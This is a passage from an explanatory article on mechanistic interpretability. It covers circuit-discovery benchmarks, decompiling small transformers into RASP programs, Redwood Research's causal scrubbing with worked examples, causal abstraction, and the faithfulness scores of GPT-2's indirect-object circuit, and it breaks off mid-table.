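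*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, calls the usual faithfulness scores "fuzzy" and therefore adds a similar network, trained for the IOI task, whose correct connections are known in advance. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 72% to 81% of the errors three methods made on InterpBench were missed connections rather than false ones. If the same holds elsewhere, published circuits are more likely to be incomplete than to include irrelevant parts.

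In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), Tan, Maynard and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which connections belong to a circuit, using examples from many networks with known circuits. Its median AUC was 0.946 on 16 unseen cases. They also found that realistic networks with known circuits are hard to make. They tried to train 30 new ones from TracrBench programs, and only 8 passed their check.

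### From finding circuits to explaining them

All these scores measure whether a method finds the right parts, but rebuilding the network also requires knowing what each part does. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can work out these roles. They gave the agents 84 InterpBench networks with the circuits already marked, 163 components in all, along with example inputs and outputs. The agents examined each component, proposed a role for it and tested the proposal with interventions. Khan and colleagues then compared the explanations with the original RASP programs.

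They tried four language models. The best result for each measure was:

- 79% of components given the right label out of five, such as "aggregator"
- 83% of networks given a correct description of the overall task
- 0.59 out of 1 for the written descriptions of what each component does, where a partly correct description earns half a point.

The first two results are less impressive than they look. An agent that gave every component the most common label would be right 44% of the time, and an agent could often work out the overall task from the examples alone. The written descriptions of components, which a builder would need most, were the weakest result.

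Khan and colleagues also tested the agents on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained language model. Claude Sonnet 4.6's explanations agreed with a published human analysis for 8 of the 10 components, but the model might have seen that analysis in training. This risk is lower for the RASP networks, which cover many different small tasks, but it isn't zero, because Lindner and colleagues had already published a full explanation of one of them, the fraction program.

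### Do trained networks learn such programs?

A compiled network proves that a transformer can carry out a given program, and researchers have recently shown that programs can also be compiled into large language models. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) describes how to compile exact circuits into the weights of pretrained models, whose designs break several of Tracr's assumptions. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists processors and a file system compiled into Qwen models, and adds a small trained network to them. But these inserted programs don't explain what the models' other weights do.

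Trained networks may well work differently from compiled ones. *ALTA* (2024), a later compiler, can produce only a small part of the possible settings of a transformer's weights, and training may produce weights outside that part. RASP also cannot express the next-token probabilities that a language model outputs, and Weiss and colleagues say they don't expect anyone to write a strong language model in it.

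They compared some of their programs with small transformers trained on the same tasks. In one task, the network had to count, for each token, how many different tokens occur equally often. The trained network reached 99.9% accuracy with attention patterns that closely matched the program's, but the training had explicitly rewarded it for matching them. Networks rewarded only for correct outputs found the program's solution "occasionally". *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) notes that the match varied between tasks and was only partial for reversing a sequence. The RASP program for reversal is just two lines long, so training may not find even a very simple program.

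A compiler could still help test explanations of trained networks. Lindner and colleagues suggest writing a program for one component, compiling it and replacing the component with the result. They point to a similar experiment by Nanda and colleagues, who replaced parts of a small network for modular addition with their own idealised version and found that performance could improve. Lindner and colleagues call this strong evidence that the explanation was correct. It is good evidence about the main mechanism, but an improvement also means the replacement doesn't reproduce the original's mistakes.

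The compiler needs a program to start from, and someone has to extract that program from the trained network. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) try to do this in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They started from the view that it was still an open question whether trained transformers contain simple programs at all.

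## Can a trained network be turned back into a program?

Some small trained networks can be turned back into programs. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on 28 simple tasks, such as sorting numbers or copying a sequence, and recovered short programs for 17 of them. They trained the networks in the ordinary way, without encouraging readability, so their experiment is much closer to the real problem of explaining trained networks than one that uses a network written by an AI agent or produced by a compiler.

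Decompilation means recovering a readable program from a network's weights. Huang and colleagues' method produces programs in D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), a variant of RASP. An aggregate operation in D-RASP can give some positions more weight than others, as an attention head can.

### Rewriting the network exactly

The method first rewrites the whole network as a program, using the fact that the residual stream is a sum. At the input, each position holds the sum of a code for its token and a code for its place in the sequence. An attention head multiplies this sum by a matrix, which is equivalent to multiplying each code separately and adding the results. The head's output therefore splits into a part that carries information about tokens and a part that carries information about positions.

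D-RASP gives each part its own variable. These variables are easier to read than the residual stream because each entry stands for a particular token or position. For example, if a head averages evenly over the letters of "noon", the token variable holds 0.5 for "n", 0.5 for "o" and 0 for every other letter.

The heads in the next layer can move each of these variables again, so the program needs a separate variable for every path that information can take through the network. In a network with four heads per layer, each variable stays in the residual stream and also passes through four heads, which makes five variables. If the feedforward layer has a separate function for each input, it doubles that number. The number of variables then grows tenfold with each layer, from 2 at the input to 20,000 after four layers.

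The program also needs a line for each pair of variables that a head compares. With four heads per layer, a one-layer network becomes a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer network becomes one of 16,201,616 lines.

Layer normalisation, the rescaling step in a transformer, complicates this. Before each attention or feedforward layer, it subtracts the average of the residual stream's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The standard deviation depends on the whole sum, so each path's contribution depends on all the others and the sum can no longer be split into independent contributions.

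Huang and colleagues therefore replace the division with multiplication by a fixed number, which they train to keep the outputs close to the original network's. Halving the entries works well if the standard deviation is always around 2, but no fixed number will work if it varies between 1 and 10 depending on the input. The rewriting is exact only for the modified network, so the method depends on the replacement barely changing the original's behaviour.

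### Cutting the program down

Nobody could read 16 million lines, so the method next removes whatever the network's outputs don't depend on. For each connection, a training process learns whether to keep it or replace it with a constant, which carries no information about the input. The process penalises both the number of connections kept and the KL divergence from the original network's predictions. It prunes connections between whole components before considering individual paths, so the researchers never have to write out the full program. On the task of finding the most frequent letter, the 56-line and 16-million-line programs shrank to the same three lines.

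The method then tries to replace the remaining matrices and feedforward layers with simple operations from a library, such as "same token", "one position earlier" or "keep only the largest entry". If nothing in the library preserves the behaviour, the program keeps a matrix of numbers or a trained feedforward function, and the researchers try to interpret it by inspection.

Library operations replaced fewer than half of the operations of each type in the published programs: 34% of the select operations, 30% of the operations that turn variables into predictions, and 19% of the feedforward operations. The sorting program has five lines, but one uses a matrix with more than 22,000 entries and another uses a trained feedforward function. The matrix has a clear pattern, in which each number being sorted attends most strongly to slightly larger numbers. But the program runs on the matrix rather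 than on that description, so its success doesn't show that the description is sufficient.

### A program for copying

The program for copying a sequence in which no token repeats is much closer to a full rebuild, because library operations replaced every matrix in it. With the variables renamed and the special rules for markers left out, it is:

```
before   = select(position, position, one earlier)
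previous = aggregate(before, token)
match    = select(token, previous, same)
next     = aggregate(match, token)
output   = next
```

The first two lines find the token just before each position. The next two find the position whose preceding token matches the current token, and read the token there. So the program looks up what came after the current token the last time it appeared.

Suppose the input is 1, 3, 4, 2, with a start marker before it and a separator after it. The first two lines give:

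| Token | start | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| previous | none | start | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

At the separator, a special rule selects the position just after the start marker, so the program outputs 1. With 1 as the current token, the program selects the position that comes right after 1, which holds 3, and outputs 3. The same step outputs 4 after 3, and 2 after 4. The position after 2 holds the separator, which the program does not copy. A learned preference for the end marker then stops the output.

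The program would fail if a token appeared twice with different tokens after it, because *next* would then be a mixture of the two. The mechanism is an induction head, which other researchers had already found in ordinary language models.

This program gave the same answers as the network on 94% of inputs. Matching answers alone would be weak evidence that the program works the way the network does, but the program also came from the network's weights, and each of its operations corresponds to a path that survived the pruning. The constants and some feedforward functions are less closely tied to the network, because the researchers trained them to reproduce its outputs.

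Decompilation can also reveal differences in how a network works that its outputs don't show. Huang and colleagues decompiled one network at two points in training. Its task was to copy sequences in which single tokens could repeat but pairs of neighbouring tokens could not. The network was more than 99% accurate at both points, even on the longest inputs. The earlier program matched the current token and the one before it separately, then added the results. The later one used a feedforward layer to combine three tokens into a single variable and matched on that.

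### How often did it work?

Eleven of the 28 tasks were algorithmic, such as sorting, counting and adding binary numbers. The other 17 were formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as all strings of correctly nested brackets at most four deep. For these, the network had to predict which symbols the rule allowed next. The networks had one, two or four layers. Huang and colleagues trained them on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task, they kept the network that did best on the longer inputs.

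They counted a decompilation as successful if the pruned program matched the network on at least 90% of inputs, a threshold they chose "based on common sense". An input counts as a match only if the program and the network make the same prediction at every position of the answer, so one differing token in a copy of 100 tokens makes the input a mismatch. But like top-token agreement, the score ignores the exact probabilities.

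| | Algorithmic tasks | Formal languages |
|---|---|---|
| Networks that generalised to longer inputs | 8 | 14 |
| Of these, successfully decompiled | 8 | 9 |
| Networks that did not generalise | 3 | 3 |
| Of these, successfully decompiled | 0 | 0 |

The 17 successes vary in how impressive they are. For three of the formal languages, the program uses no attention operations. One of these languages consists of strings of 1s, and its program is a single constant. At the other extreme, one program for an algorithmic task needs at least 19 lines. Huang and colleagues can only suggest that one of those lines may act as "a kind of correction mechanism", so having a network's code is not the same as understanding it.

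The 90% threshold also applies before the method substitutes operations from the library. The substitutions took two of the 22 published programs below 90%, one from 92% to 80% and the other from 94% to 86%. For each of these two tasks, a program from a different network stayed above 90%.

Keeping the best network for each task makes the results look more reliable than they are. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks on each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks, changing only the random starting point, and could decompile 56 of the 80. All ten sorting networks yielded programs, but only one counting network did. More encouragingly, the ten networks for finding the most frequent letter all yielded the same program, even though they had seven different sets of connections after pruning.

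### What do the failures mean?

A failed decompilation could mean that the network contains no simple program or that the method can't find the one it contains. Huang and colleagues favour the first explanation for networks that don't generalise, so they treat these failures as findings about the networks. A network that has learned a real sorting algorithm should also sort longer lists, while one that relies on shortcuts may not.

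They tested this on six networks that were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but did badly on the longest inputs. Three of the six could be decompiled when the program had to match the network only on the shorter inputs, so the obstacle for those three was their erratic behaviour on long inputs. For the other three, holding the layer normalisation fixed still reduced the match to almost zero. These three may have no simple program even for inputs they handle well, but the result directly shows only that they rely on layer normalisation.

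It is harder to explain in this way why decompilation failed for the five formal languages whose networks generalised. The method succeeded for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep but failed for a depth of 3. A short D-RASP program for depth 3 certainly exists, since changing the limit in the depth-4 program produces one, though the trained network may not use such a program. But the network got every test input right, so a failure to generalise can't explain the result.

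This decompilation and the other four failed because the assumption about layer normalisation didn't hold. Perhaps these networks use the division by the standard deviation as part of their computation. Such a computation could be quite simple and still have no short description in D-RASP. Running the method on networks trained to follow known programs, such as those in InterpBench, would show how often it misses a program that is there.

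The link between generalising and having a simple program is also weaker than the main results suggest. In the experiment with ten networks per task, none of the ten networks for one task generalised, but two still yielded programs. For another task, all ten generalised but only seven yielded programs.

### Networks designed to become programs

Decompilation is easier if the network can only learn something that resembles a program. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) modified the transformer so that its trained weights convert directly into code. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) developed a related design, the Discrete Transformer, that also handles continuous quantities.

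In the Discrete Transformer, the residual stream is a list of separate numbers. Each component appends its result to the list instead of summing it with the existing values. An attention head can only copy a number from another position, and each small feedforward unit usually combines just two numbers. Early in training, a component can read a blend of several inputs, but training gradually restricts it to one.

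Zhang and colleagues then work out what each component does. They check whether a head always reads from a fixed distance back, or picks the largest or smallest number among recent ones. For each feedforward unit, they use symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the unit's inputs and outputs. One network had to say whether the last two binary digits differ, and its program simplified to

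y = a + b − 2ab

where a and b are the two digits. If both are 1, this gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and if only one is 1, it gives 1.

The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers and had small errors on five tasks with continuous answers. But Zhang and colleagues had left out tasks whose rules their formula search couldn't express, and on one of the tasks they kept, the program was right only 2% of the time.

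The main drawback of these designs is that they change the network being explained. To find the larger of two numbers, the Discrete Transformer normally uses a feedforward unit to compute how much larger one number is than the other. When Zhang and colleagues removed the feedforward units, the model instead learned an attention head that copies the larger number. Both solutions are correct, and the architecture determined which one the model learned. A program extracted from a Discrete Transformer therefore explains that network but gives little evidence about how an ordinary transformer does the same task.

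Michaud and colleagues (2024) extracted Python programs from recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and carry a list of numbers, called the state, from each step to the next. According to Zhang and colleagues, the method, called MIPS, approximates the state with whole numbers after training and then uses symbolic regression to find the program. In their comparison, MIPS was perfectly accurate on 21 of the same 24 tasks. It doesn't require a network designed to be readable, but the state must reduce to a limited set of whole-number values, so MIPS doesn't apply to the continuous tasks.

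### Training a network to decompile

Another option is to train a second network to do the decompiling. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated about 533,000 random RASP programs, each 5 to 12 lines long, and compiled them with Tracr. They then trained a transformer to take the compiled weights as input and output the program.

They report that, in a test on 1,000 new programs, 73% of the programs the decompiler produced were functionally equivalent to the originals, meaning they gave the same outputs for the same inputs. Only 26% were identical to the original code, and 9% did not compile. Functional equivalence is a reasonable criterion because there are many ways to write the same program. In one case, the decompiler used a different function for handling negative numbers, but the value could never be negative.

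The 73% figure may still overstate how well the decompiler handles unfamiliar programs. In a sample of 10,000 generated programs, about 60% behaved identically to at least one other. Many test programs therefore probably had an equivalent in the much larger training set.

Every network in the test was compiled from a program rather than trained, and Thurnherr and Riesen acknowledge that trained weights look very different. The decompiler also had about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiled. The programs it produced were short, but Thurnherr and Riesen say it can take a person several minutes to work out what one does.

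### Beyond single tasks

The networks in these experiments are all small, and each performs one precisely defined task. A language model has many more layers and learns many different things, including grammar and facts about the world. The formula that gives 20,000 variables for a network with four layers of four heads gives about 190 quadrillion for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Pruning in stages avoids writing out all of these variables, but only if the early stages can remove most of the connections without changing the model's behaviour.

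Huang and colleagues think a whole language model probably can't be reduced to a short RASP program. They consider it more likely that language models contain short programs for particular subtasks, and the induction heads found in them support this. Other researchers have begun replacing individual attention heads in language models with code, but nobody has yet shown that D-RASP decompilation works on even one language-model subtask.

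## How does causal scrubbing test an explanation?

Decompilation aims to produce a complete program, which nobody has for a language model. Researchers more often have a partial explanation, for example that three attention heads carry the information a task needs and the other parts don't matter. Causal scrubbing tests such an explanation. The tester works out which changes inside the network should make no difference if the explanation is correct, makes as many of them as possible at once, and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

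Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, introduced the method in *Causal Scrubbing* in 2022. Its researchers were unhappy that people usually invented a new check for each explanation and then judged the result themselves. In causal scrubbing, the check follows mechanically from the explanation.

### From a hypothesis to a set of swaps

The explanation first has to take a precise form, which Redwood calls a hypothesis. It consists of:

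- a graph of the network, in which each node is a part of the computation, such as an attention head, and arrows show which parts feed into which
- a smaller graph, the interpretation, in which each node computes something a person can state, such as whether a string has as many opening as closing brackets
- a mapping from each node of the interpretation to a node of the network.

The mapping implies that if two inputs give the same value at a node of the interpretation, the network's activations for those inputs should be interchangeable at the matching part. It doesn't specify how the activations encode that value. A part of the network with no counterpart in the interpretation should not matter, so its activation on one input should be replaceable with its activation on any other input.

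The test then goes as follows:

1. Choose a random input as the reference. Its correct answer is the one used for scoring.
2. Start at the network's output and look at each part that feeds into it.
3. If the part has a counterpart in the interpretation, choose a random input that gives the counterpart the same value as the reference does. For this part, the new input takes over as the reference.
4. If the part has no counterpart, use its activation on a completely random input. Parts of this kind that feed into the same node share one random input.
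5. For each part from step 3, repeat steps 3 and 4 on whatever feeds into it, and continue back to the start of the network.
6. Run the network's own computations on the resulting mixture and record the loss.
7. Repeat this with many references and average the losses.

A head can influence the output along several paths, and causal scrubbing chooses inputs separately for each path. A single run may therefore combine activations from dozens of inputs.

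Here, a part of the network "doesn't matter" if its output holds no relevant information about the particular input. The network may well still need that output to stay in its usual range. Redwood therefore swaps in activations from other real inputs instead of zeros or averages. The swap removes that information but keeps the output's usual range and variation.

### A worked example

Suppose a network always computes (a AND b) OR c correctly from three random bits, and someone proposes that only a AND b matters.

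For the reference input a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, the right answer is 1. Since a AND b is 0, the test picks another input where it is 0, such as a = 0, b = 1, c = 0, and uses that input's activation for the AND part. According to the hypothesis, c doesn't matter, so the test takes c from a random input. If c is 0 in that input, the network computes 0 OR 0 and outputs 0, which is wrong.

Over many runs, a AND b is 1 a quarter of the time, and the output is then 1 whatever c is. In the other three quarters, the output equals c, and a randomly chosen c matches the original half the time. The scrubbed network therefore gives the same output as the original on 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 62.5% of inputs.

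This needs a baseline. The original outputs 1 on 5/8 of inputs, so an output taken from a random input agrees with it (5/8)² + (3/8)² = 53.1% of the time. On a scale from this baseline to perfect agreement, the hypothesis recovers 20%. The same calculation for other hypotheses gives:

| What matters under the hypothesis | Agreement with the original | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| a AND b, and c | 100% | 100% |
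| Only c | 81.3% | 60% |
| Only a AND b | 62.5% | 20% |
| Only a | 56.3% | 7% |
| Nothing | 53.1% | 0% |

The ranking is sensible, and a researcher who started with a AND b would learn that something important was missing. But they couldn't tell from the 20% whether the hypothesis was wrong or just incomplete. Here it is incomplete, because the network does compute a AND b.

### Induction heads in a small language model

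Redwood's first experiment on a language model concerned induction, the lookup that appeared in the decompiled copying program. Induction means finding the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting whatever came after it. If a text mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs", an induction head helps the model predict "ley".

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports tests of two induction heads in the second layer of a model with two layers of eight attention heads each and no feedforward layers. The researchers used web text that ended in tokens for which induction often helps. The model's loss on this text was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two heads received a different text from the rest of the model. All the scores are shares of this 0.053 increase.

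An attention head computes its attention weights by comparing a "query" at the current position with "keys" at earlier ones, then reads information, called "values", from those earlier positions. In the standard account of induction, the queries and values come directly from the tokens, while the keys come from a "previous-token head" in the first layer, which copies information about the preceding token to each position.

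The researchers tested the claims about queries, keys and values separately, then all together. They revised the account four times:

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| All first-layer heads contribute, but with attention weights taken from another text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
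| Four first-layer heads run normally | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| For queries, three of those heads act as if they read only the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The first revision came from noticing that many first-layer heads read partly from the current token and so change its representation predictably. The second allowed that an induction head might respond more strongly when several tokens in a row match, as " D" and "urs" both do in the Dursley example.

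The next problem was that some heads read from every earlier copy of the current token. Attention weights taken from another text point these heads to the wrong positions. Letting them run normally fixed this and raised the score to 91%, but left four heads largely unexplained. The last revision relies on the fact that, in the first layer, reading other copies of a token gives the same result as reading the token itself. The researchers accepted its slightly lower score because its account was more specific.

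The 35% is useful because it shows that the standard account leaves out most of what these heads depend on. Some of the researchers who had proposed that account predicted the score roughly correctly, so they evidently knew it was a simplification. The 86% is harder to interpret. Every node in these hypotheses passes on all the information it receives, so the test checked only which paths and positions matter, not what the heads compute. The researchers also used the score to choose their revisions, so it isn't independent evidence for the final hypothesis.

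### A bracket classifier

The second experiment did test claims about what is computed. The network had three layers with two attention heads each, and classified strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. It was 99.99% accurate on random strings. Redwood had earlier concluded that the network checks whether the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and whether any stretch running to the end of the string has more opening than closing brackets, which can't happen in a balanced string. The string "())(" passes the first check but fails the second, because its last bracket is never closed.

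According to the first hypothesis, two heads report the result of the counting check and a third reports the result of the nesting check. This recovered 88%. But the counting heads also responded to strings that begin with a closing bracket, even when the counts were equal. Adding this to the hypothesis raised the score to 93%. The researchers then added claims about where the heads get their information:

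| Hypothesis | Loss | Accuracy | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Two counting heads, one nesting head | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| Counting heads also check the first bracket | 0.30 | 91% | 93% |
| As above, plus the source of the counting heads' information | 0.53 | 87% | 88% |
| As above, but with the source of the nesting head's information instead | 0.68 | 88% | 84% |
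| Both sources | 1.22 | 82% | 72% |
| Outputs shuffled between inputs | 4.30 | 61% | 0% |

Scores tend to fall as a hypothesis becomes more specific, because it permits more swaps. The hypothesis with both sources combines up to 51 inputs in one run, 42 of them feeding the nesting head. Evidence of an error at a single position is enough to make that head signal an unbalanced string, so with this many inputs, a small inaccuracy in the hypothesis can lower the score a lot. A specific hypothesis that scores 72% may therefore contain more understanding than a vague one that scores 93%, and the scores alone are not enough to determine which is better.

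One claim was that the counting heads depend on information from a particular first-layer head, which measures the proportion of opening brackets. With this claim included, the hypothesis recovered 88%. When the researchers computed that head's output from a random input instead, the score fell only to 84%, so the head matters, but most of the 88% does not depend on the claim about it.

### What does 72% mean?

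Despite its 72% score, the scrubbed network does worse than a constant guess. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a classifier that ignored its input and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of 0.573. The scrubbed network's loss is 1.22, more than twice as high. It still scores 72% because the baseline loss is even higher. Shuffling the outputs of a very confident network produces many confident mistakes, which cross-entropy loss penalizes severely.

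Redwood's researchers acknowledged the comparison but still considered the explanation meaningful, because the scrubbed network keeps the original's extreme confidence, so each mistake adds heavily to its loss. Their point is fair, and the scrubbed network's 82% accuracy beats the 74% from always answering "unbalanced". But if recovery were measured by accuracy instead, with shuffled outputs at 0%, the same hypothesis would recover only about 54%.

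One of the method's authors later described their biggest regret about the work: "I thought I knew how to interpret the numbers". The author had once called the explanations seriously incomplete but had since become much more agnostic.

The scores also depend on which inputs the researchers choose. In the example with three bits, suppose c is 1 on only 1% of inputs. The hypothesis that ignores c now agrees with the original on 98.5% of inputs and recovers 96%, although the network hasn't changed. The hypothesis describes the network's behavior on those inputs nearly correctly, but it would badly mislead anyone who relied on it where c is often 1. If the hypothesis allows swaps only between inputs that share some property, and only one input in the dataset has that property, there is nothing to swap it with and the test can't check the claim.

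### How can a wrong hypothesis pass?

Redwood Research warned from the start that causal scrubbing doesn't always reject false hypotheses. Scheurer and colleagues (2023) looked for such cases in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, using small hand-built computations whose workings they knew. The method did well on their first task, adding four digits in a fixed order. They tested all 24 hypotheses about the order, and the scores got worse the further a hypothesis was from the true order.

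It failed when errors cancelled out. In one case, the correct answer was the sum of a list whose last entry was always 1 or −1, and the computation added everything up correctly but then added 2 by mistake. Its error was therefore always 2. The false hypothesis was that the last entry doesn't matter. Replacing that entry with one from another list has these effects:

| Swap | How often | Error afterwards |
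|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 2 |
| 1 becomes −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 becomes 1 | 25% | 4 |

The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100% even though the output changed on half of the inputs. Cancellation can happen only if the network makes errors, since swaps can't improve a network that is always right. The bracket classifier was close to perfect, so it was fairly safe from this problem. A language model always has a substantial loss, and some swaps can improve its predictions.

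Scheurer and colleagues recommend checking each input separately, which would expose the cancellation, and Redwood's researchers told them they had started doing so. Redwood still defended using the average. Part of a network's output may be random interference that has no effect on its average performance, and comparing full outputs would penalise an explanation for failing to reproduce it. Someone who wants to know why a network does well, and whether it will continue to do so on new data, may not care about the interference. But this defence is weak for a rebuild test, because a good copy should make the same mistakes as the original on the same inputs.

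A false hypothesis can even make the network look better than it is. Redwood's researchers invented a game in which a network either guesses an unpredictable bit or outputs "I don't know," which scores 0. A correct guess earns 2 points on easy rounds and 10 on hard ones, while a wrong guess loses 1 point on easy rounds and 20 on hard ones. The network therefore guesses only on easy rounds, and averages 0.25 points per round if the two kinds are equally common.

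Now suppose the hypothesis is that the network gives the correct answer on hard rounds. To scrub a hard round whose answer is 1, the test finds rounds where the hypothesised output is also 1. Half of these are easy rounds where the network happened to output 1. The test puts that output into the hard round, where it is correct and earns 10 points. The average across all rounds rises to about 2.6 because the test uses the hypothesis to select correct answers that the network doesn't compute.

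Other hypotheses pass because they explain very little. If the hypothesis is that every part of the network matters, along with all the information in it, the test has no swaps to make and the score is automatically 100%. A vague hypothesis can also pass. In an example from Scheurer and colleagues, a computation checks whether 1/x is less than 1/y, for positive x and y. The hypothesis that it checks whether x is greater than y passes perfectly because the two checks are equivalent, but it doesn't describe the steps. Redwood's researchers replied that the method can tell two sorting algorithms apart, for instance, as long as the hypothesis breaks the algorithm into steps and maps each one to a part of the network. Whoever writes the hypothesis is therefore responsible for making it specific.

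Causal scrubbing lets testers redraw the network's graph by replacing any computation with another that gives the same results on every input. They often need to do this, for example to split one head's output into a relevant and an irrelevant part. But if a network is always right, its loss is always zero, so a tester could replace the whole computation with the constant zero, and any hypothesis would pass. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call this freedom one of the approach's biggest theoretical problems in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer draft from the same team.

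Redwood proposed letting an opponent add details to the hypothesis. If an added detail changes the score a lot, the original hypothesis left out something important. In the guessing game, the opponent would add that it matters whether a round is easy or hard. The test could then fill hard rounds only from other hard rounds, where the network outputs "I don't know", and the average would fall from about 2.6 back to 0.25. Adding details doesn't help with the sum example, because a detail that stops 1 from becoming −1 also stops −1 from becoming 1, so the average error stays at 2. An opponent may also want to redraw the graph in a way that can't be combined with the original, and the researchers had no solution for this.

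The computation required also limits causal scrubbing in practice. The test follows every path through the interpretation separately, and Redwood confirmed that the number of steps can grow exponentially with the interpretation's size.

Buck Shlegeris, a coauthor, later came to think that faithful explanations of anything beyond toy models are infeasible and that no one had ever produced one, so measuring faithfulness no longer seemed very important. The experiments are consistent with this view but can't establish it, since both networks were tiny.

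### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, offer a mathematical theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a complicated network. They treat causal scrubbing as one of many methods the theory covers.

The central idea is that the simple model should predict what happens when someone intervenes on the network. The definition needs a translation, written τ, that turns the network's activations into values of the simple model's variables. For instance, τ might turn an activation of 0.97 into "a AND b is true". In its basic form, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i,

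τ(network after i) = simple model after τ(i)

Intervening on the network and then translating the result should give the same answer as translating the intervention and then making it in the simple model. The translation needs limits, because the condition can become trivial if any translation is allowed.

In practice, researchers usually test a weaker condition with interchange interventions, which swap in activations from another input and don't require writing out τ. For example, the earlier network for (a AND b) OR c can be compared with a simple model that has a variable for a AND b. On the input 0, 1, 0, both output 0. Replacing the variable's value with its value on the input 1, 1, 0 changes the simple model's output to 1. Swapping the matching activation into the network should change its output to 1 too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of random swaps after which the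 two outputs agree.

Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) explain how the approaches differ in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*. Causal scrubbing would not make the swap just described, because it makes only swaps that leave every value in the interpretation unchanged, and that swap changes the value of a AND b. It therefore tests whether the output stays the same when it should, but not whether it changes when it should. This is why the hypothesis that everything matters always passes causal scrubbing but can fail a test that uses interchange interventions. Redwood's researchers said that adding swaps that should change the behaviour might be a good idea, but that such swaps could put the network into unfamiliar states and make a correct hypothesis fail.

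In other respects causal scrubbing is stricter than ordinary interchange interventions, because it can feed different inputs into the same part along different paths. Each method accepts some hypotheses that the other rejects. Both usually compare only final outputs, so even an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% doesn't prove that the simple model is a causal abstraction, since the intermediate values might still disagree.

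A failed test is also ambiguous. As Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out, researchers have to guess which parts of the network correspond to which variables. If they guess wrong, they can miss a structure that is there.

### How much of this is rebuilding?

Causal scrubbing is a rebuild test only in a limited sense, because the network's original weights do all the computing. The tester uses the interpretation only to determine which activations may be swapped. In the three-bit example, the tester needs to know that some part of the network represents a AND b, but not how the network computes it or how the next part uses it. Interchange interventions do run the simple model, but only to compare it with the network, which still computes with its original weights.

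Causal scrubbing can also leave intact the parts of a network that the hypothesis does not cover. In one experiment, Variengien applied it to GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification but let every feedforward layer along the circuit's paths keep the correct input, because the original analysis had not studied those layers.

One of the bracket experiments came closer to rebuilding part of the network. The researchers wrote a formula to predict the output of the head that measures the proportion of opening brackets. They split the head's true output into the formula's prediction and a remainder, then replaced the remainder with one from a random input. The network could therefore use only what the formula had captured about the current string, and the score stayed at 88%. This is some evidence that the formula describes how the head encodes the proportion. However, giving this head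 a random input had lowered the score by only four points, so the test could not easily detect a bad formula.

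## What do circuit faithfulness and completeness scores measure?

Causal scrubbing is demanding, so most researchers who think they have found a circuit instead ablate the rest of the network and check whether the behaviour remains. They usually call the score faithfulness. The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads.

### The indirect object identification circuit

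In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The next word should be Mary, the indirect object. One way to find it is to list the names so far, discard any that occurs twice, and output the remaining one.

Wang and colleagues traced the computation backwards from the output and found 26 attention heads that seem to work in this way. The main groups are:

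- Duplicate-token heads, which detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and record where.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject), which carry this information to the end of the sentence and make the next group attend less to "John".
- Name-mover heads, which attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Some heads in the circuit lower the score of the correct name. Wang and colleagues speculate that these "negative name movers" protect the model from being confidently wrong.

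The performance measure, F, is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name, averaged over many sentences. A logit is the raw score that a language model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. F was 3.56 for the full model, which ranked the correct name higher 99.3% of the time.

To run the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The average contains no information about which name is repeated, but it does preserve the information that a name should come next. Writing M for the model and C for the circuit, they measured faithfulness by

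|F(M) − F(C)|

which should be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads, so the circuit also ran with every feedforward layer in the model intact. When they removed all the feedforward layers after the first, the model could no longer do the task. The 87% therefore measures the 26 heads together with many feedforward layers that nobody had explained.

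### Faithful but incomplete

A circuit can score perfectly on faithfulness and still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a network has two components, A and B, that each do the whole task, and the network succeeds if either of them works. A researcher finds only A. Scoring success as 1 and failure as 0 gives:

| | Full network | Circuit containing only A |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 1 | 1 |
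| A removed | 1 | 0 |

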